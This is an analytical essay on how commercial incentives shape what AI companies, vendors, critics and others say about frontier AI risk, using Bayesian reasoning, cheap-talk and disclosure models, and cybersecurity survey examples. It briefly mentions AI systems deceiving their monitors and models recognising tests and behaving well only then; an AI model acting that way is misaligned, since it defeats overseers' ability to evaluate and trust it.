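# How commercial incentives distort public signals about frontier AI risk

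## Who speaks about AI risk and what each gains

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models write text and software, answer questions on most subjects and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study from the summer of 2025, reserves the term for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. California's law SB 53, enacted in September 2025, instead covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

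These companies are also the main source of public information about how dangerous their models are. Other parties, including investors, chip makers, security firms, insurers, campaigners and critics, also have something to sell or to lose. Most of them talk about AI risk in public, and what the public believes affects how much money most of them make. Their statements may still be true, but to learn from them, a listener needs to know which answer benefits each speaker, and how.

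The main dangers are misuse, where a person uses a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes, for instance by deceiving its monitors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill treats either kind of risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

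Much of the evidence on the dangers of AI comes from the companies that develop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, draws on AI companies' own security analyses for its finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. It also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat that work because developers publish only part of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up in training and the results of internal tests. Building a comparable model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

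People outside the companies also cannot test the strongest models, because they have no access to them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they sell. One of these, a research version of Anthropic's model Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over 150 years. The gap between internal and public models may last. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release.

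Some of the secrecy has ordinary reasons. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) accepts that models and the methods for testing them are legitimate trade secrets, which forced disclosure could reveal to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds it still unclear what companies should reveal about models they use only in-house, and proposes that they report on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Under SB 53, the largest developers send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state keeps the summaries confidential. The public therefore learns about unreleased models mostly from what companies choose to publish and what their staff tell reporters.

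### Capability, danger without safeguards, and danger with them

"This model is dangerous" can mean three things. It can refer to the model's capabilities, the harm that would follow if the model were available without safeguards, or the residual risk. Residual risk is the harm to expect once safeguards are in place, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring what its users do.

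The companies separate these quantities in their own procedures. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes testing a version of the model without safety measures to establish a baseline level of risk, then assessing the risk that remains with the measures in place. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates Capabilities Reports, on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, from Safeguards Reports, on how well the protections work. An internal group of safety leaders reads both and advises on the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

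How dangerous a model would be without safeguards depends not only on its capability but also on who uses it and what they lacked before. A model that explains laboratory methods well may help a beginner a great deal but adds little for a trained virologist, which is why Meta separates high-skill from low-skill attackers in its threat scenarios.

Residual risk can change even when the model does not. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use a model for a serious attack, and safeguards stop 99 percent of them, so ten get through. If someone then publishes a trick that lowers the safeguards' success rate to 95 percent, fifty get through, with no change in the model's capability. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies keep checking their safeguards after release, because new attacks can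 require new safeguards even when capability has not changed.

Public arguments tend to conflate the three, so opponents can both be right without answering each other. A sceptic points out that no released model has caused a catastrophe, which is evidence about residual risk. A company points to alarming results from a model with its safeguards off, which is evidence about the danger without them.

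A company that sells access to a model has a fairly clear interest in claiming high capability, high danger without safeguards, and low residual risk with them. Capability is what it sells. Danger without safeguards serves as further proof of capability, and it makes the company's safeguards look valuable and its control over access look necessary. Low residual risk reassures customers and gives regulators less reason to intervene. Together, these claims present the product as immensely powerful and the company as able to be trusted with it. An honest company with a powerful and well-guarded model would say the same thing, so the public cannot tell from the message alone whether it is true.

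A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download has a different preference. Users can modify the model to remove its safeguards, so its residual risk is close to its risk without them. This developer can advertise the model's capability, but it needs the public to believe that the model poses little danger even without safeguards.

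### What each party gains

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes companies with multi-billion-dollar valuations and a strong incentive to beat each other to market. He acknowledges that profit can also favour safety if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which makes investors an audience for nearly everything the companies publish. For most of the other parties, the interests below are inferred from how they earn their living. They show what each party would gain if people held a particular belief, not that anyone has tried to spread it.

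| Party | Gain if the public thinks the danger high | Gain if the public thinks the danger low |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Investors and customers take danger as a sign of power; governments treat the company as a strategic partner | Quicker releases, lighter rules, customers who trust the product |
| Rivals with weaker models | Regulators or nervous customers hold back the leader | The leader's advantage looks like hype |
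| Open-model developers | Fear of a few companies controlling powerful systems strengthens the case for wide access | Governments let them publish models that nobody can recall |
| Chip makers | Belief in powerful AI sells chips, and governments pay for computing as a strategic asset | Fewer limits on exports and on large training runs |
| Investors | Stakes in the leading companies rise with belief in their power; anyone betting against the shares gains from fear of bans | Less fear of lawsuits and halted releases |
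| Employees with shares | The same rise in price, and more standing for those who work on safety | Releases go ahead and the shares hold their value |
| Security vendors | Customers buy protection | Customers accept the AI features in the vendors' own products |
| Insurers | More demand for cover, at higher premiums | More businesses adopt AI and need policies for it |
| Campaign groups | Donations and a hearing from legislators, for groups that want regulation | The same, for groups that oppose it |
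| Authors who sell scepticism | A bigger target, and more readers for the rebuttal | A reputation for having been right |

Every party in the table has something to gain. The same party can profit from alarm in front of one audience and from calm in front of another. A chip maker such as NVIDIA benefits if its customers expect AI to transform the economy and if export officials think its chips are harmless abroad. NVIDIA also has a stake as an AI developer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists it among twelve developers with published safety policies. Sceptics can profit too. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) promises readers a way to fight the industry's hype, and demand for such a book depends on that hype.

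An AI company's statements about risk often reach several audiences at once. When asked about its employees' fears, Anthropic told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might slow down even if that hurt the company. Regulators, job candidates and, since the company's share sale in November 2026, ordinary shareholders could all read that reply, and each could like it for a different reason. Companies also have an interest in how dangerous their competitors look. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm publicly that the situation has changed, and it would have to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

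A party's interests are not enough to predict how it will behave. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry-aligned groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so it fits poorly with the common explanation that large companies support regulation to keep out small competitors. A wish to look responsible and a belief that the law was a good idea would explain Anthropic's support equally well. Employees are no easier to predict. Some of the insiders in Mills's account want their companies to stop training new models entirely, which would probably not raise the price of any shares they own.

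### Threat inflation and threat deflation

Someone can have an interest in exaggerating a risk without doing so, so identifying exaggeration requires a standard. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011), a critique of American cybersecurity policy, adopts political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall's definition of threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". That standard is hard to apply to frontier AI because a disinterested analyst would need access to the models and the test results, and mostly lacks it.

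A narrower standard compares what speakers say with their own evidence. Threat inflation, in this sense, is presenting a danger as greater than that evidence supports, and threat deflation is presenting it as smaller, including by leaving evidence out. A company that publishes three reassuring test results and omits an alarming fourth has deflated the threat, even if every published sentence is true.

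Neither definition depends on what happens afterwards. If someone has good grounds for a one-in-ten chance of disaster, saying one in ten does not inflate the threat even if no disaster comes, while announcing a near-certainty does, even if disaster strikes the next day.

The case that Brito and Watkins use as their model meets both standards. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government told the public that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger, even though the CIA had already investigated the claim and concluded that it was false. Accusations of inflation need evidence as much as warnings do, and their charge about cybersecurity is weaker by these standards. They complain that a prominent commission gave the public little evidence for its alarm, but they also mention that it had received classified briefings. This shows that the public could not check the commission's claims, but only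 the briefings could show whether the commission exaggerated what it had seen. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called their conclusions incorrect.

### Lying, sincere bias and selection

Some AI industry leaders may stoke alarm about AI on purpose, but the public would hear much the same warnings if those leaders believed what they said, or if their companies had hired people who already believed it. Many accusations against the industry still assume intent. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), for example, describes alarm about AI as something that industry leaders deliberately cultivate and use as a weapon.

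SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects honest mistakes, as well as many biased statements that developers sincerely believe.

People can be sincerely biased when the evidence allows more than one reading. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognised the test. An employee whose bonus depends on the release can sincerely believe the model is safe, while a researcher whose grant depends on public concern can just as sincerely believe it recognised the test. However, one participant told Field and colleagues that academics avoid talking about runaway AI progress for fear of losing funding, and another said that raising it risks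 being taken for a crackpot.

Selection can distort public signals about AI risk even if no individual is biased. Participants in the same study said that "deep believers" in the power of AI tend to leave academia for the frontier companies. If the believers leave and the doubters stay, company staff will sound both more alarmed and more excited than professors, even though nobody has changed their mind for money. Funding can similarly select which topics get studied. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers neglect addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, lists corporate incentives and legal compliance among five reasons why some risks get more attention than others, though it presents the list as largely its authors' perception. News coverage is also subject to selection, because employees who are content with their company's safety work have little reason to call a reporter.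 So is the interview study, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to talk, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

Another possible explanation for the divide between companies and universities is that insiders know more. One participant said that people at the companies had watched earlier objections to rapid progress fail one after another. The interviews cannot separate this explanation from selection or bias, because the people with the closest view of the models are mostly those with a stake in them. Interviewing more employees would not help much, since whatever drew the first ones to the company probably drew the others too.

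## How much an interested party's claim is worth as evidence

A listener can learn something from a speaker with money at stake if the speaker would sometimes have said something else had the facts been different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the listener can learn.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To take account of a statement, the listener multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the statement is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

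new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. The company that built the model wants to look powerful. It will announce the ability with probability 0.9 if the model has it, and with probability 0.6 if the model lacks it, perhaps because its staff read ambiguous test results generously. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so an announcement raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27 percent.

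Suppose an outside tester makes the same announcement. The tester also reports a real danger with probability 0.9, but raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, and the estimate rises to about 69 percent. The company and the tester are equally likely to report a real danger, so the difference between the two estimates comes entirely from their false alarm rates.

The company's silence is also evidence, because it stays silent with probability 0.1 if the model has the ability and 0.4 if it does not. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the estimate to about 6 percent. The company claims abilities so readily that if it says nothing, the model probably lacks the ability.

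The pattern reverses for a company that would rather hide danger, perhaps because its customers are nervous. Suppose it announces a danger with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. Its announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 8, almost as high as the outside tester's, but its silence lowers the estimated probability of danger only from 20 percent to 14.

| Speaker | Announces if the danger is real | Announces if it is not | Estimate after an announcement | Estimate after silence |
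|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Outside tester | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |
| Company that gains from calm | 0.4 | 0.05 | 67% | 14% |

Silence lowers the estimate in every row because the only alternative to silence is an alarm. In practice, a company can also publish reassuring evidence. Suppose the company that gains from calm would publish a clean test result 80 percent of the time if its model lacked the dangerous ability, and could not produce one if the model had it. The probability that it publishes nothing would then be 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.15 if it is not. Silence would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise the estimate from 20 percent to 50 percent. How a listener should interpret a company's silence therefore depends on what the company would have liked to publish.

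All these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any company. The false-alarm rate matters most and is the hardest to measure. If the company that gains from alarm raised false alarms with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, its announcement would raise the estimate to 43 percent. An observer can roughly gauge the rate by counting how often the company has called a model dangerous and outsiders later found it ordinary.

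Several announcements are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If three companies judge separately and each announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise an estimate of 20 percent to 46 percent. If two of the companies are repeating the third, the estimate would rise only to 27 percent.

### A motive does not refute a claim

A profit motive affects this calculation through the false-alarm rate. The more a company gains from alarm, the further that rate may rise from 0.6 toward 0.9. If it reached 0.9, the announcement would be equally probable whether or not the claim was true. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls such news neutral. The estimate should then stay at 20 percent, because the announcement would be no reason to raise or lower it.

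An announcement counts against the danger only if the company would be more likely to make it about a harmless model than about a dangerous one. This is possible, since a company with a weak model may need the publicity more. But a critic who argues this needs evidence about that particular company beyond the fact that it profits from attention.

Discovering a motive can still lower someone's estimate a great deal. A listener who thought the company was as reliable as the outside tester would have arrived at 69 percent, and should drop to 27 percent after learning about the company's incentives. This correction removes weight that the listener should never have given the announcement. The company's motive has no bearing on the other grounds for the original 20 percent.

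*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online companion to a book arguing that the race to build superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone, reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers. It argues that whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger matters a little for how far to trust them, but has almost no bearing on how smart machines would behave. It adds that researchers with no corporate incentives gave such warnings years before today's AI companies existed. Having no product to advertise removed one source of false alarms, but these researchers also had no modern systems to test, so their warnings depended entirely on the quality of their arguments. The writers count themselves among these early researchers and now have a book to promote, but that interest doesn't refute their claims either.

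Some people advise ignoring the executives and examining the arguments about AI directly. That is sound advice for questions readers can examine themselves. It helps less with an unreleased model, because the company's own testimony may be most of the evidence, and readers have to decide how much to discount it.

The same applies to reassuring claims. An open-model developer profits if people think its models are harmless, so its claim that they are is weak evidence. The models may well be harmless, though, and the profit motive is only weak evidence that they aren't.

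### Evidence that anyone can check

Listeners who can check the evidence themselves do not need to judge the speaker's honesty. Suppose a company publishes a method, which it says its model found, for breaking into a widely used program. If other engineers run the method and it works, the company's desire for attention is no reason to doubt that it works.

Engineers can confirm that the published method works, but they cannot tell from it how many attempts failed, and that number affects how strongly a success suggests that the model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed at such a break-in on half of its attempts and an ordinary model on 5 percent. One success in a single attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the dangerous model. But if the company lets the model try 100 times and publishes only a success, an ordinary model would succeed at least once with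 probability 0.994, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

A system card, the document in which a company reports tests of a model's abilities and safety at release, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Each result may be accurate, and readers may be able to reproduce some of them, but they may not know which other tests the company ran.

### Cheap talk

Many statements about AI risk come with no evidence that a listener could check. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if the speaker also loses nothing by making it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

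In the model, a speaker privately observes a number and sends a message, and a listener then takes an action that affects them both. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's (2024) graduate course at MIT sets out a standard version in which the number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let the number be how dangerous an AI model is, the speaker the company that built it, and the action how strongly a government responds. The government wants its response to match the danger. The company wants a response stronger by a fixed amount, called the bias, perhaps because it hopes for government contracts. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the response it wants. Suppose the bias is 0.1.

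Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. If the government believed the company's figures, a company with a danger level of 0.5 would report 0.6. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would start adding 0.2, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

Vague messages do better, because the next message up would provoke a larger overreaction than the company wants. Suppose it says "low" if the danger is below some cut-off x and "high" if it is above. The government's best response to "low" is the middle of the lower range, x/2. Its best response to "high" is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. A company exactly at the cut-off must find the two equally good, or companies just to one side of it would switch messages. Since that company wants a response of x + 0.1, this has to be the midpoint of the two responses:

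x + 0.1 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

The solution is x = 0.3. The government responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". A company whose model has a danger level of 0.2 would like a response of 0.3. It honestly reports "low" because the resulting response is only 0.15 below what it wants, while the response to "high" would be 0.35 above.

Three messages cannot work at this bias. The same condition must hold at every cut-off, so each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small L is. Smaller biases allow more detail, with up to three messages at a bias of 0.05 and seven at 0.01. At 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so the government learns nothing.

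Even two vague words reduce the government's average squared error by 63 percent compared with hearing nothing. Wolitzky points out that both sides prefer the more informative outcome in this version of the model, so the company also suffers from the distrust its bias creates. If its AI model's danger level is 0.9, the company can't convince the government that this is worse than 0.4, because it would say "high" in both cases.

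"Low" is more precise than "high" because it means the danger is between 0 and 0.3, while "high" means it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. If the company instead wanted a response 0.1 weaker than the danger warranted, the cut-off would move to 0.7, and its warnings would be more precise than its reassurances.

All this assumes that the government knows the company's bias and takes its words seriously. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game also has an outcome in which the listener ignores all messages, so the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully and sends meaningless ones. That can be the only outcome if the speaker wants the same action whatever the truth is. If a company always wanted as much alarm as possible, it could not tell the government anything about the overall level of danger.

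A company might still be able to tell the government which danger is worse. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a company that wanted alarm of any kind could credibly say whether its testers worry more about hacking or about biological weapons. This works only if the company has no preference between the two, and a company that also sells protection against hackers would prefer alarm about hacking. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, since even a slight preference might determine what the seller says.

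### When sceptical listeners force disclosure

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, at one end of a continuum. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Most corporate statements about AI fall between the two. For instance, SB 53's ban on false statements makes lying expensive but not impossible.

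If a speaker cannot lie, a sceptical audience can in theory work out everything the speaker knows. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

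The same thing should happen with safety tests. Suppose every company has a verifiable score from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), with each score equally likely, and wants to look safe. If the public treated silence as an average score of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 would publish. The remaining companies would average 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. The average would then fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. Only companies with a 1 would stay silent, and the public would be able to infer their score.

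Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer responds to withheld data with what he calls "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst that the salesman's report allows, the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant to the purchase.

The argument depends on demanding assumptions, including that the seller's claims are specific enough for someone to check easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which nobody can verify, partly because it is unclear what "best" means. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's claim, while "Our model refused 990 of these 1,000 requests" is like the diamond's weight, at least if outsiders can get the requests and the model.

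Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Suppose half the companies in the example never ran the test. A silent company might have a bad score or no score at all. If companies with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and the untested ones average 3, the silent companies average about 2.6 overall. Companies with a 1 or a 2 are then better off saying nothing, so the chain of disclosures stops before it reaches them. Milgrom acknowledges that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An auditor with access to a company's files might be able to verify that, but a member of the public reading a system card cannot.

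Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, fewer than the salesman has. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a system card publishes five of twenty results, the reader should assume that the other fifteen are no better than the weakest of the five, but to do this the reader has to know that there were twenty.

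Assuming the worst about a frontier AI company's silence is also difficult because the listener must know what the company would regard as the worst. If a company wants to look safe, it hides a test in which its model helped a novice with a biological weapon, but if it wants to look powerful, it hides a test in which the model was useless. Companies want both, depending on the audience, so their silence about such a test may hide either result. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the listener is strategically sophisticated and knows the party's preferences. With a less sophisticated or less informed listener, competition between several parties is not generally enough either, though it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Two AI companies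 can compete for customers and still share an interest in convincing investors that AI is powerful.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in the laboratory. Participants acting as senders held private information and could disclose or withhold it. Receivers then had to act on the sender's message or its absence. Senders also stated how they believed receivers would act, and receivers stated what they believed about the information they had not seen.

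Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, though nearly everyone would have disclosed if the theory held completely. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about silence, so senders who hid bad news were mostly right to expect that they would get away with it.

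In the five-score example, if the public is lenient and reads silence as a 2.5, companies with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. Their true average is 1.5, so the public overrates them by a full point on average. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. The public usually doesn't get such feedback about AI companies either, so it has little chance to learn how suspicious to be when they leave something out.

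### Signals that cost something

A listener who cannot check a claim can look at what the speaker gives up. An act is a costly signal if someone who did not believe the claim would lose too much by doing it. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 theory of education. In Milgrom's summary, talented workers signal their talent to employers by getting more higher education than less talented workers do. This works only if education is harder or more expensive for the less talented. If the state paid students generously enough, everyone would enrol, and employers could no longer infer talent from a degree.

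A delayed release can signal danger in the same way. Suppose a delay costs a company $200 million in sales. A company that thinks its model is dangerous, and expects an early release to cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost business, will wait, while one that thinks its model is harmless will go ahead. An observer can then infer from a delay that the company thinks its model is dangerous. But if delaying also brings publicity worth $300 million, both companies delay and the observer learns nothing. The same happens if the company doesn't yet have the computing power to serve customers, or can charge a few of them more for early access.

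The sacrifice that backs a claim does not have to achieve anything. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studied speakers who can destroy money as well as send messages, building on earlier work by Austen-Smith and Banks on how this can make more communication possible. He proved that as the amount speakers can burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk alone, so a token sacrifice adds little to words. Anthropic gave up almost nothing by telling Mills that it might slow down. Actually slowing down would have been a signal, and its strength would have depended on how much revenue the company lost.

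Grossman proposes warranties for qualities that nobody can check. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but can easily tell when it breaks down. A promise to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one, so buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. He also gives the example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss. Persuading a client this way costs less than reviewing all the lawyer's past cases.

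An AI company could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes. A promise to pay $1 billion after a disaster has an expected cost of $1 million if the company thinks the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, and $100 million if it thinks the chance is one in ten. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway, promising a larger payment costs it nothing and is not evidence of its confidence. Warranties also work better for reassurances than for warnings, because a company that warns of danger does not normally owe anyone money if the danger does not appear.

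A statement against the speaker's own interest is persuasive for a related reason. When the company that gains from calm announced a danger, the announcement had a likelihood ratio of 8, because the company would rarely make one without cause. Wolitzky similarly says of cheap talk that if everyone knows a speaker wants to seem high on some scale, it is natural to believe a speaker who admits to being at the bottom.

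The confession is weaker evidence if another audience rewards it. Suppose the company's customers dislike danger but its investors see it as a sign of power, and the company needs the investors more. It might then behave like the company that gains from alarm, announcing a real danger with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6. Its announcement would raise the estimate only to 27 percent, however much it upset the customers. A company may also confess to something that was about to leak, or admit a small fault so that people will believe a larger boast. An employee who gives up a bonus to warn the public may expect a book contract or a job with a campaign group.

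Critics who say that a company gained back what it sacrificed still have to show that the gain was large enough. A few days of press coverage would not make up for $200 million in lost sales, and a public warning may also hurt the company by spurring rivals to build the same ability. If the gain offsets only part of the loss, the sacrifice is weaker evidence than it looked but still worth something.

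## What cybersecurity shows about sellers who measure the threat

Computer security companies gain from alarm and have published estimates of the danger for decades. Outsiders have checked some of the best-known estimates. Victims of computer crime often have the opposite interest and prefer to keep quiet.

### Why the sellers do the measuring

A buyer usually can't tell how secure a product is. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, explains the consequences with economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. A town has 20 cars for sale. Ten are good and worth $2,000, and ten are "lemons" worth $1,000, but buyers can't tell them apart. A buyer who picks at random should offer no more than the average value, $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left and the price falls to $1,000.

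Ross Anderson, a Cambridge engineer who started the economic study of information security in 2001, saw the same problem in software. A vendor may sincerely believe that its program is secure, but customers cannot check, so they refuse to pay extra for security. They choose programs by what they can judge, such as the price and the user interface, so developers put their effort there. A break-in reveals poor security, but if none has happened, customers cannot easily tell whether the program is secure or they have been lucky.

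A security vendor that cannot prove its product is better than a rival's can still convince customers that they need protection, and a large estimate of the threat helps. News of breaches also seems to help vendors. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004), an event study, compares share prices around breach announcements with what the wider market would have predicted. Companies that announced a breach lost about 2.1 percent of their value within two days, while developers of security products gained about 1.4 percent. Investors evidently expected breaches to bring those developers business, which gives security firms a motive to publicise breaches, including real ones.

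Victims, by contrast, have reasons to underreport attacks. According to Moore, many firms do not disclose an attack unless the law requires it, and those that do tend not to discuss what it cost them. Banks could sometimes also pass the loss to customers. US banks have long had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction, whereas British banks in the 1990s could often argue that the customer had been careless with the PIN. Britain had more fraud per head because its banks had less reason to pay for preventing it. In *Economics*, a chapter of his security textbook, Anderson (2020) draws the general lesson that systems fail when the people guarding them do not suffer from the failure. Blaming customers also distorts the statistics, since a bank that attributes a theft to a careless customer need not count it as a failure of its own security.

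The same crimes can therefore produce a high figure from a vendor and a low one, or none, from the victim. Averaging the two figures does not solve this. If true losses were $100 million, vendors reported $1 billion and victims admitted to $10 million, the average would be $505 million, about five times the true figure. To correct the reports, an observer would need to know the size of each bias, and could learn that only from the true figure.

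Vendors' interests also affect which threats they describe. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) compared public threat reports by commercial security firms with those of independent research centres. The firms concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on civil society groups, which can rarely afford expensive protection. Even if every commercial report were accurate, someone who relied on them would underestimate how often hackers target civil society groups.

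### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Many estimates of the cost of cybercrime come from surveys. Researchers ask a sample of people what they lost, take the average and multiply it by the population. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows that this method can produce badly wrong estimates even if nobody running the survey intends to mislead.

In a survey of 1,000 people that stands for a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the estimate. One person who falsely reports a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion.

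Mistakes in the other direction rarely make up for this, because nobody can report a loss below zero. If 20 of the 1,000 respondents were real victims who lost $500 each, honest answers would give a national estimate of $2 billion. If all 20 denied their losses, the estimate would fall by $2 billion, but the single false claim of $50,000 would raise it by $10 billion.

The US Federal Trade Commission came close to such an error in its 2006 survey of identity theft, which reached 4,917 people. Its analysts threw out two answers, one as "not identity theft" and the other as "inconsistent with the record". Keeping both would have raised the estimate from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion, in line with the commission's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. Florêncio and Herley conclude that either identity theft dropped sharply in 2006 or all three estimates are extremely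 noisy. Much of the apparent drop could have come from excluding those two answers.

Surveys of sexual behaviour have the same weakness, but researchers can detect the error in them. Men report between three and nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, which is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. The gap almost disappears among the 90 percent of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, so a few men who report very large numbers account for most of it. Researchers can't check cybercrime surveys this way, because those surveys have no second group whose answers must match the first.

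Surveys are even less reliable when the crime is rare. If a crime affects 2 percent of people, a survey of 1,000 will find about 20 victims, and if their losses are as unequal as American wealth, one person will account for about half of the total. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one survey of 4,000 people by the research firm Javelin included about three victims of phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or account details. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent habitually make things up, half of all reports could be invented. Victims may also be more likely to respond than everyone else. If they are five times as likely, the survey will find roughly five times too many of them.

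Reporting errors can push such estimates down as well as up, although Florêncio and Herley claim they always push them up. A victim can understate a loss by no more than its full amount, but a few losses are enormous, and a company that hides a $5 million theft cancels out a great many small exaggerations. A small survey can also miss the largest victims. By the paper's figures for American wealth, the richest 0.01 percent of households hold about 11 percent of the total, and nine out of ten surveys of 1,000 households would miss that share even if everyone told the truth. The paper does show that one unchecked answer can multiply an estimate several times, and that readers of most published surveys cannot tell whether this has happened.

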